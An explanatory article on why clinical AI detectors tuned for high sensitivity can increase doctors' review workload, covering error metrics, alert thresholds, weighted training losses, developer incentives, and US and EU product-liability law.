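# Why clinical AI built to miss as little as possible can give doctors more to review

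## What clinical AI tools flag and how their errors are measured

Clinical AI tools scan medical images, vital signs or written records and flag items for a clinician to check. A flag can be a mark on a scan, an alert on a ward screen, a warning about a note or a line in a summary. Hospitals buy these tools mainly to catch disease that a hurried doctor might overlook. But a flag can help a patient only after someone has checked it, so a tool that flags many items can leave doctors with more to check than they had before.

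On a CT scan of the head, fresh blood inside the skull looks brighter than brain tissue, and software can mark a bright patch as a possible bleed. Calcium and some streaks produced by the scanner also look bright, so the radiologist compares the marked patch with the slices above and below to decide what it is. The decision affects treatment, since a patient with a bleed may need surgery, while a patient with a suspected stroke can have a clot-dissolving drug only if there is no bleed. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for a national network in the United States and saw such marks on their screens. The radiologists remained responsible for the final reading. Only 12 of the 65 agreed that false alerts were infrequent enough to be acceptable.

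### Who builds the tools and who answers for the flags

The head-CT overlay is an image detector. Companies build most of these, and regulators clear them for a stated use. For example, the US regulator of medical devices, FDA (2025), classed one head-CT product as "triage and notification software", which draws attention to suspicious scans. The maker usually also sets the threshold, the score above which the software raises a flag. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two products at their factory settings because probability scores and adjustable thresholds were not available for both. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* urges hospitals to adjust thresholds when needed, but accepts that local recalibration depends on what the product supports and what the law permits. A radiologist reads the flags and signs the report.

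Ward risk scores use a stream of data about one patient. The best-studied recent example is the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, from the American health-records company Epic Systems. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and the model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals belonged to organisations using it in August 2025. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Epic suggests a threshold of 25 as a starting point, and each health system then chooses its own after local testing. Staff on the ward see the alert, and the treating clinician decides whether to start treatment.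 Not every ward score involves machine learning. Hospitals across NHS England use NEWS2, which experts devised from clinical experience and which draws only on vital signs. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* nevertheless describes the same complaint about NEWS2, a high number of false positives.

Prescribing alerts appear while a doctor is ordering a drug. Most follow fixed rules about allergies, interactions and doses, though some newer systems learn from past orders which prescriptions are unusual. Suppliers of record software and drug databases write most of the rules, and hospital pharmacists and committees decide which ones to switch on. The doctor reads the alert, then changes the order or overrides the warning, and signs for the final order either way.

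Language models, which generate text in response to text, are now used to flag problems in written medical records. Some check a doctor's note for contradictions or omissions, although the clinician who signs the note is responsible for it. Others condense a long record into a summary, and the doctor may have to compare each line with the original. AI companies train the models, while record suppliers, start-ups or a hospital's own staff write the instructions, called a prompt. The threshold for flagging may be just a sentence in that prompt. An instruction to report anything that could possibly be wrong sets a low threshold, even though nobody has chosen a number.

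In each of these arrangements a clinician signs off last, but that does not settle who is accountable when a tool fails. *From Algorithm to Bedside* advises hospitals to decide before deployment whether it is the vendor, the institution or the clinician.

### Counting the errors

*Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of a commercial detector, RAPID ICH, with the verdict of two senior neuroradiologists on 844 head CTs. The scans came from emergency patients at a Danish hospital over three months in 2021.

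| | Bleed present | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool raised a flag | 55 true positives | 203 false positives | 258 |
| Tool raised no flag | 8 false negatives | 578 true negatives | 586 |
| Total | 63 | 781 | 844 |

A true positive is a flag on a real bleed, and a false positive is a flag on a scan without one. A false negative is a bleed that the tool left unflagged; a true negative is a clear scan that it left alone. Four measures follow from these counts:

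- **Sensitivity** is the share of real findings that the tool flags: 55 of 63, or 87.3%.
- **Specificity** is the share of cases without the finding that the tool leaves unflagged: 578 of 781, or 74%.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV)** is the share of flags that turn out to be real: 55 of 258, or 21.3%.
- **Prevalence** is the share of all cases that have the finding: 63 of 844, or 7.5%.

The word "recall" needs some care, because it has two meanings in this literature. Machine-learning papers use it for sensitivity, so that high recall is a virtue. In papers on cancer screening, recall means inviting a screened person back for more tests, and a high recall rate means many worried people and many extra appointments. From here on, "sensitivity" covers the machine-learning sense and "call-back" the screening one. (Machine-learning papers also have their own word for PPV, which is "precision".)

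Nearly four in five of the flags in the Danish study were false, partly because the tool was poor. The hospital was running version 1.0, and Antulov and colleagues measured a specificity some 20 points below the 94.3% given in that version's regulatory filing. The filing for version 3.0 gave 100%. A first-year radiology resident who read the same scans did much better than the software, finding 60 of the 63 bleeds and correctly clearing 709 of the 781 other scans. The resident gave the right answer for 91% of patients, but 72 of the resident's 132 positive calls were still wrong.

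This happens because there were twelve times as many scans without a bleed as with one. A small error rate in a large group can produce more false positives than a small group can supply true ones. The general relation is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A 2026 meta-analysis, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, pooled 51 studies and found a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 95.3%. A tool with those figures, applied to the Danish scans, would raise about 60 true flags and 37 false ones, so most of its flags would be right. If only 17 of the 844 patients had a bleed, a prevalence of 2%, the same tool would raise about 16 true flags and 39 false ones. About seven in ten flags would then be wrong, even though the tool would be right about 95% of all scans.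 For a tool with this sensitivity and specificity, false flags start to outnumber true ones when prevalence falls to a little under 5%.

*Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2024) describes an American hospital's trial of a detector for blocked brain arteries. The tool's sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 92%, as good as the manufacturer had advertised. But only 2 of the 48 patients had a blockage, and two thirds of the flags were false. The radiologists thought the tool inaccurate, and the hospital withdrew it. The manufacturer had quoted a PPV (the share of flags that are correct) of 95 to 98%, from patient groups in which about half had the condition. The exact percentages would probably change a good deal in a sample larger than 48, but with the same sensitivity and specificity, a tool's PPV rises and falls with how common the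 condition is. In *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment*, a bleed detector had a specificity of only 84.6%, but four in five of its flags were correct because 197 of the 495 scans showed a bleed.

AI flags are therefore not mostly false in every clinical setting. For bleed detectors in unselected emergency patients, the meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* puts PPV at roughly 50 to 61% and describes that burden as manageable. PPV also varies between products. In *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran four bleed detectors on the same 436 emergency scans, 12% of which showed a bleed. Sensitivity was similar, at 85 to 92%, but PPV ranged from 57 to 98%. The highest figures may be somewhat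 inflated, because the study excluded patients with metal artefacts or surgical material in the head, and past surgery can cause false positives. Antulov and colleagues traced 24 of their 203 false positives to past surgery or tumours. Still, the gap in PPV between the products is real, and it came from differences in specificity of less than ten percentage points.

Evaluators of ward scores must also decide what to count as one case, because a patient who stays for days gets hundreds of scores, whereas a scan gets one reading. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the Epic model both ways on nearly 32,000 hospital stays. They first used only the highest score from each stay, taken from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, from the whole stay. At the threshold of 25, this gave a PPV of 14.5%, or about 6 false alerts for each true one. They then checked hour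 by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a high score. PPV fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The hourly figure is closer to what staff would face if every high score produced an alert. But many hospitals mute repeat alerts for some hours, so it probably overstates the number of interruptions.

Wong and colleagues counted by hospital visit, across 227,091 visits to four health systems, and found PPVs between 13 and 26%. They had set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The model therefore missed 40% of cases, yet 74 to 87% of its flags were false. Aiming for very high sensitivity can produce many false flags, but a rare condition that is hard to predict will produce them even at a lower sensitivity.

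### How flags add work

False flags are the most obvious source of extra work. In the Danish study, thickened membranes around the brain accounted for 71 false flags and harmless calcium deposits for another 58. Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed radiologists who complained of similar false flags, and a third of them agreed that the extra time spent on false positives outweighed the tool's benefits. The *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* includes one study in which false flags added a median of 1 minute 14 seconds to the reading time per affected scan.

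A flag can also be correct and make no difference to the patient. *Incidental pulmonary embolism in patients with cancer* tested a tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs on scans done for other reasons. The tool was very accurate, with three false positives, and it found clots that the original reports had left out, which may well have helped some patients. But the researchers warned that doctors might order unnecessary further scans to confirm the smaller clots. The usual error measures don't capture this extra work, because a flag on a trivial clot counts as a true positive and raises PPV. Even a tool with a PPV of 100% could lead doctors to investigate findings that would never have caused harm.

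Other flags repeat what the doctor has already seen. Several radiologists in the teleradiology survey said the software mostly marked obvious bleeds. Other evidence suggests that this is typical of head CT. The trade outlet Diagnostic Imaging reported on a prospective study of 9,954 scans in which radiologists found 98.6% of bleeds without AI and 98.9% with it, which was not a significant difference. When doctors already find nearly every bleed, nearly every true flag must be a repeat. Each repeat still takes a little time, perhaps a glance to confirm that the mark matches the doctor's own finding.

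An alert is less likely to repeat what a doctor already knows if it arrives before the doctor has formed a view. Wong and colleagues compared the timing of the sepsis scores with the moment when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test for poor circulation). When they used only scores from before that moment, the model identified patients with sepsis almost as well. For the patients it flagged before clinicians acted, the median lead time ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the hospital. Most of the model's alerts were false, but a fair number of the true ones seem to have come before doctors suspected sepsis.

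The burden on doctors depends on the review load, which is the number of items they must check multiplied by the time each one takes, and not on the number of flags alone. Some developers explicitly aim to miss as little as possible. The eye-scan software in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, for instance, had thresholds set in advance for a sensitivity of 99%. Such a tool would be expected to flag more, and in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* the most sensitive of three bleed detectors did have the lowest specificity. But the four products that Kim and colleagues compared showed no such clear trade-off. Whether a tool built to miss little increases the total that doctors must check also depends heavily on what happens to the cases without a flag. A radiologist who must read every head CT in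 full has to check the flags on top of the existing work, whereas a screening service that lets software clear some images without a human reader may have less to review overall, even if many flags are false.

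## How the alert threshold sets the number of items to review

A chest X-ray model might score one film at 0.03 for pneumonia and another at 0.71. A threshold between those scores would flag only the second film. If the maker lowers the threshold, the model keeps all its old flags and adds some new ones. A few of the new flags will be for patients who have pneumonia, and others will be for patients who don't. Sensitivity and the number of false flags therefore tend to rise together.

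Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, ran one model on 15,786 chest X-rays from a year at a university hospital in Munich. At the maker's threshold, the model flagged 30% of the films for consolidation, a cloudy patch that can mean pneumonia. At a much lower threshold, it flagged 76%. A radiologist had read a random sample of 200 outpatient films and found consolidation in 47. In this sample, the model caught 25 of the 47 at the maker's threshold, with 20 false flags. It caught 38 with 49 false flags at an intermediate threshold, and 46 with 108 at the lowest. The first reduction added about two false flags for each extra finding, and the second added more than seven. The sample is small, but the number of false flags per extra finding typically rises as the threshold falls.

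### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how a detector performs at every possible threshold. The vertical axis is sensitivity, and the horizontal axis is 1 − specificity, the share of healthy cases that the detector wrongly flags. At the highest threshold the detector flags nothing, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up and to the right, reaching the top right corner when the detector flags every case. A detector that guessed at random would follow the diagonal between the two corners. A good detector's curve climbs steeply at first, then runs almost flat. On the flat part, a small gain in sensitivity requires a large increase in false flags.

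Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it (AUC). *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains it as the probability that the model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. But the AUC describes the whole curve, and a hospital works at one point on it. *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* reports on a model with an AUC of 0.97. The model had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 79% at one threshold, and 93% and 87% at another. Across the study's 1,910 cases, the more sensitive threshold would find about 22 more abnormal films and wrongly flag about 110 more normal ones.

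The curve also leaves out prevalence because both its axes are shares, so the curve alone cannot show how many items doctors will have to review.

### An illustrative example with 10,000 cases

Suppose a detector scores 10,000 cases, of which 100 (1%) have the disease. The healthy cases' scores form a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on 0. The diseased cases' scores form another of the same width, centred 2.5 standard deviations higher. These numbers are invented, but the detector would be good, with an AUC of 0.96.

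| Sensitivity | Missed cases | False flags | All flags | PPV | False flags per extra finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1,104 | 1,194 | 7.5% | |
| 95% | 5 | 1,943 | 2,038 | 4.7% | 168 |
| 99% | 1 | 4,267 | 4,366 | 2.3% | 581 |

Going from 90% to 95% sensitivity finds five more patients and adds 839 false flags, or 168 for each patient. Going from 95% to 99% finds four more and adds 581 false flags for each. The number rises because these patients' scores are similar to those of healthy people. A threshold of 1.22, well above the healthy average, catches 90 of the 100 diseased cases. To catch 99, the threshold has to fall to 0.17, close to the middle of the healthy scores, which flags 43% of the healthy cases.

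If every false flag took 1 minute 14 seconds, the median delay in one study of a commercial tool, doctors would spend about 23 hours on false flags at the 90% setting and 88 hours at the 99% setting. That is about seven more hours for each of the nine extra findings. The time may be well spent if the finding is a curable cancer, but may not be if another test would pick it up the next day.

Real scores rarely follow two neat bell curves, and the number of false flags added for each extra abnormal case caught depends heavily on prevalence. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* tested software that set aside films it scored as normal and left the rest for a radiologist. Of the 1,670 films, 1,191 were abnormal. The supplier's default setting left 37 normal films for review and set aside 311 abnormal ones. A more cautious setting left 225 normal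 films for review and set aside only 60 abnormal ones. The change added less than one false flag for each extra abnormal film caught, because most of the films near the threshold were abnormal. But it also reduced the share of the hospitals' chest films that radiologists could have skipped from 36% to 15%.

### When a lower threshold is worth it

Decision theory gives a rule for choosing the threshold from the cost of a false flag, C_FP, and the cost of a miss, C_FN. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that such costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness, not just money. They only have to be on the same scale.

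Take a patient whose probability of disease is p. If the tool raises a flag, the flag is false with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the tool stays silent, it misses the disease with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false flag are equally harmful, the tool should flag any case that is more likely diseased than not. If a miss is 9 times as harmful as a false flag, the threshold falls from a 50% chance of disease to 10%, and if it is 99 times as harmful, to 1%. A tool that uses such a low threshold can therefore make the right decisions even when most of its flags are false, provided that misses really are that harmful.

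Doctors had a version of this rule before clinical AI. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic model, which gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat. Its formula is 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with C_FN and H with C_FP makes the two formulas identical. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that clinicians have made little use of the model, partly because its thresholds often seem implausibly far from those used in practice.

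It is hard to agree on how much worse a miss is than a false flag. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which surgeons can use to choose between a conservative operation and a more extensive one. A common recommendation is to choose the extensive operation at a probability of 10% or more. Anyone who follows it accepts up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, which means accepting anywhere from 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one down to 1.5. Developers and hospitals may disagree even more, since misses and false flags have different consequences for each of them.

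The rule can also be applied in reverse, to work out how many false flags a miss must be worth for a chosen threshold to be optimal. In the 10,000-case example, there are 99 healthy people for every diseased one. At the threshold for 90% sensitivity, the bell curve for diseased cases is 0.92 times as high as the curve for healthy ones, so among people who score exactly at that threshold, there are 99 ÷ 0.92, or about 107, healthy people for each diseased one. Lowering the threshold slightly would add about 107 false flags for each extra diseased case found, and raising it slightly would remove about 107 for each extra miss. The threshold is therefore optimal only if one miss is worth about 107 false flags. At 95% sensitivity the figure is about 266, and at 99% it is about 1,460.

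A developer who promises 99% sensitivity has in effect accepted the last of those exchange rates, perhaps without working it out. Van Calster and colleagues criticise fixed targets for this reason. They write that a target of at least 90% sensitivity can require very different thresholds depending on specificity and prevalence, so it has no basis in decision theory, even though it sounds reasonable. With the same detector and target, if prevalence in the example were 10% instead of 1%, the 95% setting would imply that one miss is as bad as 24 false flags rather than 266.

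Rudolph and colleagues used a different kind of limit, and stopped lowering the threshold once an extra percentage point of sensitivity raised the share of flagged films by more than a percentage point. This takes the workload into account. But for consolidation, which about 24% of their outpatients had, it allows roughly four extra flags for each extra case found, while for a collapsed lung, which only 2.5% had, it allows about 40. A collapsed lung may deserve ten times as many checks, but the limit depends on how rare the condition is, regardless of how dangerous it is.

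The cost rule needs real probabilities, but a score of 0.04 does not always mean a 4% chance of disease. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a practical alternative, which is trying many thresholds on past cases, adding up the cost of the errors at each and keeping the one with the lowest total. When the threshold is a sentence in a language model's prompt, there may be no score to adjust. The rule also assigns the same cost, C_FP, to every false flag. One more check may do little harm in a department with time to spare, but in a busy one it can delay another patient's care. C_FP therefore probably rises with the number of flags, which would make very low thresholds worse than the formula suggests.

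### Several detectors on one patient

A threshold that produces an acceptable number of false flags for one detector can produce too many when a hospital runs many detectors. The Munich model alone checked each film for four conditions. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, cites a cleared detector of lung clots with a specificity of 95%. If a hospital ran 20 detectors with that specificity on every patient, each for a different condition, and their errors were independent, about 64% of patients with none of those conditions would receive at least one false flag (1 − 0.95^20). To reduce that share to 5%, every detector would need a specificity of about 99.7%.

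Independence is a strong assumption. A metal implant or a patient who moved during the scan might confuse several detectors at once. If all 20 made their errors on exactly the same patients, only 5% of healthy patients would receive a false flag, but each of them would receive 20. The average stays at one false flag per healthy patient in both cases. Correlation changes how the flags are spread over patients, and it reduces the review load only if a doctor can dismiss several of them with one look. (Errors that avoided each other would be worse than independent ones, and could in principle put a false flag on every patient.)

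*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on how often detectors raise false flags on the same scans. It compared three bleed detectors on the same 3,902 head CTs from a Stockholm hospital. The detectors raised 238 false flags in total, on at most 209 different scans. If the errors had been independent, the flags would have fallen on about 233 scans, so there was some overlap, although the data do not show exactly how much. The overlap may have been modest because the products made different mistakes. One mostly mistook the falx, a fold of membrane between the halves of the brain, or a nearby vein for a bleed. Another rarely did, and more often marked ordinary brain tissue. The trade outlet AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* reports a similar pattern for chest X-ray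 devices. Their agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tools in each comparison looked for the same disease, and detectors for different diseases could overlap more or less.

Even a single detector can behave like a stack of detectors, because it may examine hundreds of places in one scan. *An AI deep learning algorithm for detecting pulmonary nodules on ultra-low-dose CT* evaluated a tool for finding small lumps in the lungs. On 870 emergency scans, the tool placed 1,862 marks, about four on each scan that had any. Expert radiologists judged that 104 of the marks needed follow-up. The emergency radiologists had reported 59 lumps, of which 18 needed follow-up. The tool therefore found nearly six times as many relevant lumps, but it also made about 20 extra false marks for each additional one. A hospital that counted flagged scans instead of marks would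 record 458 items to review, about a quarter of the actual number.

### Building the preference into training

A developer can also favour sensitivity before anyone sets a threshold. A neural network learns by adjusting itself to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong its answers are on the training examples. An ordinary loss penalises calling a cancer harmless as much as calling a harmless mole a cancer. A weighted loss multiplies the penalty for one of these errors, so the network learns to avoid it even if it makes more of the other.

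Elkan proved that reweighting the training examples can have the same effect as moving the threshold. Suppose a miss is as bad as 99 false flags, so that the right threshold is a probability of 1%. A developer can train the model as usual and flag everything above 1%, or count each healthy training example as 1/99 of an example and flag everything above 50%. In theory, the two methods flag the same cases. A hospital that received the second model would see a threshold of 50%, with no sign that it stood for a real probability of 1%. Elkan recommended training on the data as they are and setting the threshold afterwards, because reweighting had little effect on some standard methods of the time. This order also makes the value placed on a miss easier for a hospital to see and change.

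*Risk-Calibrated Learning* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) uses the weighted approach, penalizing an image classifier's errors according to how dangerous they are. Confusing two harmless conditions, or two kinds of cancer, carries a penalty of 1. Calling a harmless condition malignant carries a penalty of 5, and calling a malignant one harmless carries 20. The paper compares this approach with focal loss, a common method that concentrates training on difficult examples but doesn't account for which way an error goes.

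Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates report that, on a public set of skin images, the most dangerous errors fell from 121 to 56 and sensitivity rose from 61% to 82%, but false alarms rose from 176 to 252. They acknowledge that this means somewhat more work and a risk of alarm fatigue, but call this burden "negligible compared to the irreversible nature of a False Negative". They argue that a missed diagnosis can be fatal, while a second look costs only money.

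The reported numbers of false alarms are probably wrong, because they seem to include the misses. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022), the test set has 1,512 images. With the older method, the classifier was right on 80.9% of them, which leaves about 289 errors. Of these, 113 were confusions within the harmless or the malignant group, so about 176 were confusions between the two groups. That total should include both the false alarms and the 121 misses, but the paper reports 176 false alarms alone. The same calculation for the new method gives 252 errors between the groups, which again equals the reported number of false alarms. If both figures include the misses, false alarms more than tripled, from about 55 to about 196, instead of rising by the reported 43%.

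On this dataset the trade-off still looks good. The new method avoided 65 misses and added about 141 false alarms, or roughly two for each extra cancer it caught. But about 20% of the test images showed a malignant or precancerous lesion. In a population of 10,000 with a prevalence of 1%, the same error rates would give about 21 extra findings and raise the number of false flags from roughly 450 to 1,610. That is about 55 more false flags for each extra finding, or about 30 using the published counts. Doctors may well think a melanoma is worth 55 second looks, but someone would have to do more than a thousand of them, so the added work is not "negligible".

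Another problem with the argument is that if false flags had no downside, the best policy would be to flag every patient, as Elkan showed for any case where a false positive is no worse than a correct negative. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates came close to this in one experiment. When they kept the penalty for a miss at 20 and cut the penalty for a false alarm to 1, the classifier missed under 4% of the malignant lesions but labeled most images malignant. They rejected that version. Elsewhere in the paper, they warn that false positives can lead to unnecessary biopsies and advise developers to set the penalty according to the highest false-positive rate that clinicians can tolerate. That advice is sounder than the claim that false flags have a negligible downside, because it treats the doctor's time as limited.

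The comparison also doesn't show whether the new loss made the classifier better or only more cautious, because it includes each method at only one setting. Based on the corrected counts, and assuming two equal bell curves, a lower threshold could have given the older classifier the same 82% sensitivity with roughly 180 false alarms, compared with about 196 for the new one. On the skin images, then, lowering the threshold may have worked about as well as using the new loss. The results on prostate tissue were mixed. One network missed fewer cancers and became more accurate overall, while another cut its miss rate from 10.7% to 0.8% but lost 13 percentage points of accuracy.

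### A better model moves the whole curve

The trade-off between misses and false flags holds for one detector with one ROC curve. A better detector has a higher curve, so a hospital that switches to it can have fewer of both. In the Stockholm comparison, Aidoc's detector missed 17 of 176 bleeds and raised 39 false flags. The other two missed 64 and 68 bleeds and raised 94 and 105 false flags. All three ran at their makers' default thresholds. Lowering the threshold of either weaker product would have reduced its misses but added to its false flags, which were already more than twice Aidoc's. The four products that Kim and colleagues compared each had their own curve too, which is why they showed no clear trade-off.

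A new version of the same product can also make fewer false marks. *Clinical Comparison of Two Versions of a Commercial Artificial Intelligence System* tested software that looks for aneurysms, weak bulges in the arteries of the brain. The newer version, which added a second-stage filter, cut false marks from 1.16 to 0.88 per scan. Sensitivity was almost the same, at 93.9% against 94.3%. The researchers did not measure whether doctors read the scans any faster.

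A model with a higher AUC can still perform worse at the setting a hospital will use, because two ROC curves can cross. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) simulated sepsis alerts with Epic's model and with a competing model built using XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method. Epic's model had the higher AUC, but the XGBoost model did better when staff had low or moderate capacity to respond, because it found more true cases in that part of the curve. A hospital choosing between two products should therefore compare them at the number of flags its staff can check.

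Whether a better detector gives doctors less to review depends on where its maker sets the threshold. If the bell curves in the 10,000-case example were 3 standard deviations apart instead of 2.5, the detector could run at 95% sensitivity with about 868 false flags. The weaker detector raised 1,104 at 90%, so the better one would halve the misses and give doctors less to review. But the maker might prefer to advertise 99% sensitivity. At that setting, the better detector would raise about 2,480 false flags, over 500 more than the weaker one raised at 95%.

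## Why developers set tools to miss as little as possible

When software fails to flag a bleed, doctors often discover the mistake later. The patient gets worse, a second scan shows the bleed, and a doctor goes back to the first scan. The hospital still has that image and may also have a record of the software's output. *Seven Key Questions on AI, Liability and the Shifting Standard of Care* (Hall, 2026) reports that the radiologist Christoph Wald and colleagues see growing reasons for hospitals to keep AI outputs, version numbers and audit logs. These records make it easier to trace a miss to a particular product. A miss also involves an identifiable patient, who may sue.

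A false flag usually has fewer lasting consequences than a missed finding. The radiologist looks at the mark, decides that it is calcium and moves on. The hospital pays for that time through the radiologist's salary. Nobody charges the developer for it, and a developer that bills by the scan or by the year receives the same fee however many false flags the radiologist reviews. Some false flags lead to needless biopsies or drugs, and those patients may have a complaint too.

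### How unpaid review time lowers the threshold

Under the cost rule from the previous section, a tool should flag a case when the probability of disease exceeds C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN). A developer that considers only its own costs will replace each term with the part of that cost it bears. If it bears the same share of both costs, the shares cancel and the threshold doesn't change. If it bears a larger share of the cost of a miss than of the cost of a false flag, the threshold falls.

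In the example with 10,000 cases, the setting with 90% sensitivity was right if one miss was as bad as about 107 false flags. Suppose that ratio is correct when harm to everyone is counted, but the developer bears all the harm from a miss and only a tenth of the harm from a false flag. The developer will then act as if a miss were as bad as 1,070 false flags. It will lower the threshold from a 0.93% chance of disease to 0.09%, which raises sensitivity to 98.6% and false flags from 1,104 to about 3,790. Doctors will make roughly 310 extra checks for each extra patient found, although the assumed ratio justifies only about 107.

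At 1 minute 14 seconds per false flag, that is about 55 more hours of work. If 20 radiologists share it, each loses less than three hours over 10,000 scans and may not notice. A development team can also create this extra work by accident if it counts needless tests as the only harm of a false flag and forgets the time spent on checking.

The same arithmetic can also lead a developer to accept more misses. Suppose courts reject most claims against developers, so the developer bears a tenth of the cost of a miss, but annoyed customers make it bear the full cost of false flags. It would then choose a sensitivity of about 64%, with only 160 false flags. Developers therefore have reason to set tools to miss as little as possible only if they bear a good part of the cost of misses, as well as not paying for review time. Their share of the cost of misses depends partly on the law.

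### How an American patient could sue a developer

*Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine*, an overview of American law, considers developers more exposed to product liability than to ordinary negligence claims. A patient might allege a poor design, a failure to warn of a risk, or a manufacturing fault. For a design claim, many jurisdictions require the patient to show that a workable and affordable alternative existed. A lower threshold is an obvious candidate, because the same model might then have flagged the patient's scan, at almost no cost to the developer. The developer could reply that the lower threshold would also have flagged thousands of healthy people. It is hard to predict which argument a court would prefer.

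Many claims may fail before that point. Courts have often hesitated to apply product liability to software, and the few cases have had different outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* describes a case in which a court dismissed a claim against the maker of a surgical robot because the patient could not show how its error messages and failure had caused the injuries. Another court upheld a jury award against a developer whose software made a catheter keep burning heart tissue.

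The learned-intermediary doctrine limits failure-to-warn claims. It holds that the maker of a medical product owes its warning mainly to the doctor, who is expected to understand the product and apply it to the patient. A developer that clearly tells hospitals its tool misses one bleed in ten may have done most of what the doctrine requires. This gives the developer a reason to publish the miss rate, but less reason to reduce it. Hall reports that Wald and colleagues doubt the doctrine fits newer models that draft whole radiology reports, because the radiologist may have no immediate way to verify the output.

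The doctrine does give a developer one reason to flag more. Once the tool flags a possible problem, the doctor decides what to do next. If the doctor wrongly dismisses the flag, the developer can point out that the tool caught the problem, which it can't do if the tool raised no flag. This is probably the most direct connection between American law and a low threshold, although it is an argument about incentives, not evidence of what developers do.

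Federal law also protects some developers. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act stops states from holding medical devices to safety requirements that differ from the federal ones. This can block lawsuits under state law, an effect called preemption. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court applied preemption to a device that had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device with 510(k) clearance, which requires only that a device be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Court has not settled whether preemption applies to De Novo devices, which are new products of low or moderate risk.

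Most clinical AI takes the 510(k) route. For example, the FDA cleared Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage software by finding it substantially equivalent to an existing device. Most developers therefore cannot count on preemption. They are still protected, though, because courts are hesitant about software and a doctor stands between the product and the patient, so they have little reason to fear liability for a miss. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* warns that this traditional protection could lead developers to release products too quickly and leave doctors and hospitals with the liability.

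### The European Union's new liability rules

European law now exposes developers more directly to liability. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software as a product. As corrected by the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), it covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs products that were on the market before then.

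Under European Union law, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. If its whole purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. The law's preamble gives the example of a smoke alarm, and a bleed detector seems fairly similar. A single miss would not prove a defect, since nobody can reasonably expect a detector to catch every bleed, and neither would the existence of a better product. But a warning protects a developer less than it does in the United States because, according to the preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

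A doctor's mistake also gives the developer less protection. If a defective tool fails to flag a bleed and the radiologist also misses it, the radiologist's error does not reduce what the developer owes the patient. The developer's contract with the hospital cannot limit the patient's claim either. The patient still has to prove the harm, the defect and the link between them.

The directive also makes it easier to find out how a developer chose its threshold. A patient with a plausible case can ask a court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, if the request is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. If the developer fails to disclose what it should, the court must presume a defect. It must also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if the patient shows that it is likely but would face excessive difficulty proving it. The preamble mentions machine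 learning and innovative medical devices as possible sources of this difficulty. The developer can rebut each presumption.

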